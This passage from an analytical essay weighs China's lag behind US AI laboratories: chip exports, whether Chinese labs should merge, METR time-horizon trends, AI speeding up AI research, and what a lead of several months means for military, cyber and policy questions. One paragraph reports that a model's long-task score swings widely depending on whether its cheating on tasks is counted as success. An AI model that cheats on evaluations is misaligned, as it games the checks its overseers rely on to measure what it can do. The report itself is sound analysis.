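Another reason is that the new Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies anyway. Epoch AI estimates that about half the chips smuggled to China in 2025 were Blackwell chips, and companies could legally rent more in other countries. The November 2026 rule targets renting, so it may test the forecasts better than 2025 did.

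The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made a more careful forecast. It predicted that China's chip shortage would worsen as demand grew, but warned that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Exports on that scale would have more than doubled the compute inside China, but the small deliveries reported by August suggest that they have come nowhere near it. The council exaggerated Huawei's weakness when it wrote that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch's estimates, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times what Nvidia ships that year.

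### The case for keeping the laboratories apart

The strongest reason for Beijing to keep its laboratories separate is that nobody knows in advance which one will do best. In early 2025, officials choosing a company to lead a merger would probably have picked DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just drawn worldwide attention. Yet the six models that set Chinese records on Epoch's index in 2026 came from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. A merger around DeepSeek might have broken up the teams that built them.

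Separate laboratories can also try different ideas. Suppose three laboratories each have a one-in-three chance of finding the next important method in a given year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 per cent. A merged laboratory would have more chips for each experiment, but it would need a 70 per cent chance to do as well, and that would be hard to reach if one group of managers decided what everyone worked on.

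Rivalry can also waste computing power. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than the final training of models, and other laboratories seem to do the same. Three separate companies may therefore use scarce chips to repeat each other's failed experiments. Chinese laboratories have avoided some of this waste by publishing their methods. If they start keeping their best work secret, they will duplicate more of it, and a merger will look more attractive.

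The value of pooling also depends on how large a training run must be to stay near the frontier. Competition works well for China as long as several of its companies each have enough chips for such a run. If the runs grow four- or fivefold a year while China's chip supply grows more slowly, fewer companies will have enough, and eventually perhaps none will. Pooling would then be worth more than the formula suggests, because without it China might have no company able to train a leading model.

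## What a lead of several months is worth

China could stay six months behind the US for years while the capability gap between the two countries' best models kept growing. This would happen if progress kept speeding up in both countries, because six months of progress would then amount to a larger difference in capability.

### The same lag at different speeds

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model can finish about half the time. If the horizon doubles every D months and a Chinese model follows the same path L months behind, the American model's horizon is 2^(L/D) times as long.

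METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In July 2026, scaling01 put the doubling time at four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

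This table shows how many times longer the leader's horizon is:

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, a model six months behind it would have a horizon of about 13 hours at the latest pace of progress, or about 22 hours at the old pace.

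Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that the months are "denser" now, meaning that each one contains more progress. Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months was among the shortest China had managed, but at a four-month doubling time it represents as much progress as 7.7 months did at the old pace. Mowshowitz also thinks that although the lag in UK AISI's cyber tests has shortened, the gap in actual progress is nearly unchanged.

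The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would affect American and Chinese models alike, so it should not change the ratio between their horizons.

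Inconsistent scoring would distort the estimated gap more. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The second figure is about 24 times the first, which equals about 18 months of progress if time horizons double every four months.

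A time horizon 2.8 times as long also doesn't make a model 2.8 times as able. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps.

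AI progress may not have accelerated in every subject. Epoch AI finds the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

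### How much AI speeds up AI research

Progress could accelerate further if AI does more of the research behind new models. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

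Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public evidence allows a milder reading. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a jump when the first Mythos model arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. The difference matters for forecasts because a one-time jump, unlike a faster rate, doesn't keep adding to the lead.

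In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster researchers must have become. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Better models come from more training compute and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, the rate of algorithmic progress would have to triple for the overall rate to double. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold speedup in algorithmic progress.

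Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guesses that about ten times as much is needed. Anthropic's staff informally report 12 times.

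Other estimates are much lower. A July note by METR (2026) started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives 2.8 times as much research (the square root of eight), not counting any help with other work. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR suspected that even these were too high.

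Experiments could in principle settle this, but they are becoming hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that many software developers would no longer join a study that made them do some tasks without AI. Those who still join are probably the ones AI helps least.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures completed work instead. In October, OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46 per cent of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The improvement was fast, but the October rate implies a horizon of a few hours on real research, compared with a working week on METR's tests.

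Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger difference at 80 per cent reliability. Extrapolating from METR's data gives September's best model a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal data imply about 12 minutes and Google's about nine. This is partly because METR's tasks, unlike most real work, are self-contained and clearly specified. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, and even a modest number of those would sharply lower an 80 per cent horizon. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If horizons on real research generally grow at this slower rate, a six-month lag is worth less than the table suggests.

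### Whether a short lead can become a lasting one

Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of its Chinese rival and its research suddenly doubles in speed, while the rival continues at the old pace. Measured at that old pace, the American laboratory makes two years of progress over the next year and the Chinese one makes one year of progress, so the lead grows from six months to 18.

The speed-up would take time to appear in the measured lag. The lag would stay at six months for the first six months, because the Chinese laboratory would still be passing levels that the American one had reached before the speed-up. After a year it would have grown to only nine months. A stable lag in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI-assisted research has given the American laboratories no advantage.

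If the Chinese laboratory instead gets the same speed-up once its own models are good enough, it follows the American path six months late, and the lag stays at six months indefinitely. The difference in ability still doubles. The lag grows only if the Chinese laboratory gains less from equally good AI, or if the American laboratory uses its advantage to hold the Chinese one back.

Chips are the most plausible reason China would gain less. AI systems that do research run on the same chips as everything else, so a laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer copies of them and test fewer ideas. There is no public measurement from inside a Chinese laboratory to compare with METR's, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown.

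Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is cautious about how far AI can accelerate its own development. He divides the process into three steps: better models do more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Anthropic's results made him more confident about the first step. On the second, the fact that speed doubled without an obvious shortage of compute rules out the strongest claims that experiments limit progress, but the limit could still appear later. Cotra's "naive" extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Davidson's doubts about compute are a good reason not to treat that as the default.

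The opposing argument is that leads shrink over time. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the best American model's lead on Chatbot Arena fell from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent between January 2024 and February 2025. Yet private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and only $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling computing costs and the practice of publishing methods and models.

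Those percentages are score gaps, so they can't show how many months China gained. The longer record supports Abiri better, because the lag since 2023 on Epoch's index has never exceeded 14 months. But although diffusion erodes the value of each ability, it doesn't end the lead of a country that keeps producing new ones. The routes by which ideas spread are also narrowing, now that DeepSeek plans to restrict its best weights and American companies are making distillation harder.

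### Armed forces and companies

Much of the value of a lead depends on how quickly anyone can use it. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems.

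A country can have the best AI model and still not get it to its own army, mostly for practical reasons. Military systems need clean data, secure computers, clear lines of authority and people who answer for mistakes. Many AI systems also need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so troops can't build them into weapons or field equipment. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, but it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk.

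A lead can still be worth something when adoption is slow. If both armies need 36 months to bring a new model into service, the country that starts six months earlier also finishes six months earlier. The lead disappears only if the other army is at least six months faster, taking 30 months or less. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that China is faster because it can direct its technology companies to work for the military. But legal authority doesn't supply clean data or trained officers, and the article gives no adoption times for either army. Its figures are for civilian use, where the United States ranks 24th in the world at 28 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in Singapore.

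The years of delay also apply mainly to the first system. Once an army has the software, data and procedures in place, it may be able to switch quickly to a better model, and a lead of a few months in model quality could then matter more.

In the economy, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a decisive advantage, while China is betting on wide adoption of cheap ones, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). American firms spent an estimated $490 billion on AI in 2025, but by May 2026 the productivity gains had not yet appeared in national statistics. A model several months old may sort a company's invoices just as well as the newest one. A lead of several months is worth much more where the newest model can do something valuable that no older model can.

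### Cyber operations

Hacking is the clearest example of such work. The targets are already software, so a team can start looking for flaws the day it gets a new model. JPMorganChase warned that Mythos and similar models could "widen capability asymmetries overnight". Kimi K3's poor score on ExploitBench suggests the gap was still large three months after Mythos Preview reached its first users.

A lead gives defenders a limited time to fix flaws. The software maintainers who got Mythos Preview early had about seven months before a Chinese model matched its general ability. Maintainers who fixed a flaw in three months did so in time, but a hospital that installs updates once a year got little from the head start.

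An attacker can benefit from a short lead even after it ends. An intruder who gets into a network while the defender has no comparable model may be able to stay there after the defender catches up. So the argument that militaries adopt AI too slowly for a short lead to matter fails for cyber operations, even if it holds for tanks and aircraft.

### What follows for policy

American officials and companies cite both long and short estimates of China's lag, often for opposite purposes. Supporters of export controls can cite a long lag as proof that the controls work, or a short one as a reason to tighten them. Opponents can argue that controls are unnecessary if the lag is long and have failed if it is short.

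The length of China's lag does not settle whether to restrict chip exports. Judging the controls' effect requires an estimate of what the lag would be without them, since a six-month lag is compatible with controls that achieved nothing and with controls that stopped China from drawing level. Mowshowitz calls it "actively suicidal" to answer a strong Chinese model by selling China more compute. That follows if more chips would shorten the lag, whatever its present length. Chip companies argue that export restrictions cost them the revenue they need to stay ahead, which depends on how much they would sell and what they would do with the money.

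A short Chinese lag is also not enough to make the case against regulation. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban never took effect. Abiri identifies three premises behind such arguments: that a lead will last, that rules would slow development enough to endanger it, and that the security gained by arriving first outweighs the security lost by rushing. A short lag makes each month of delay look more harmful, but it also counts against the first premise, because it shows how soon rivals catch up.

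Whether the second premise holds depends on the rule. The White House has a voluntary 30-day review for new models. If it delayed every American release by a month, a public lag of six months would shrink to five. Assuming horizons double every four months, customers would have models with horizons about 16 per cent shorter than they would have had without the delay. The review would not necessarily slow research inside the laboratories, but a rule that stopped training would.

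In May 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to work on keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was willing to talk "because we are in the lead". He may be right, but Beijing has its own reasons to fear such models in the hands of criminals or terrorists, whether it is two months behind or twelve.

People who want American laboratories to slow down can treat the lead as the time available for doing so. That time lasts until China reaches America's present level, which can take longer than the usual lag suggests. Mythos Preview kept its lead for about seven months, although the public lag on the Progress Index was under three months when Kimi K3 came out. Chinese laboratories would also have no new American models to learn from during a pause, which would probably slow them down.

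But the lead belongs to the country, so no single company can use it to pause development on its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a close rival to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, came out only 16 days after it. If Anthropic had paused for six months, OpenAI would have overtaken it long before Moonshot did. A pause of that length would need an agreement among the American laboratories or a government order.
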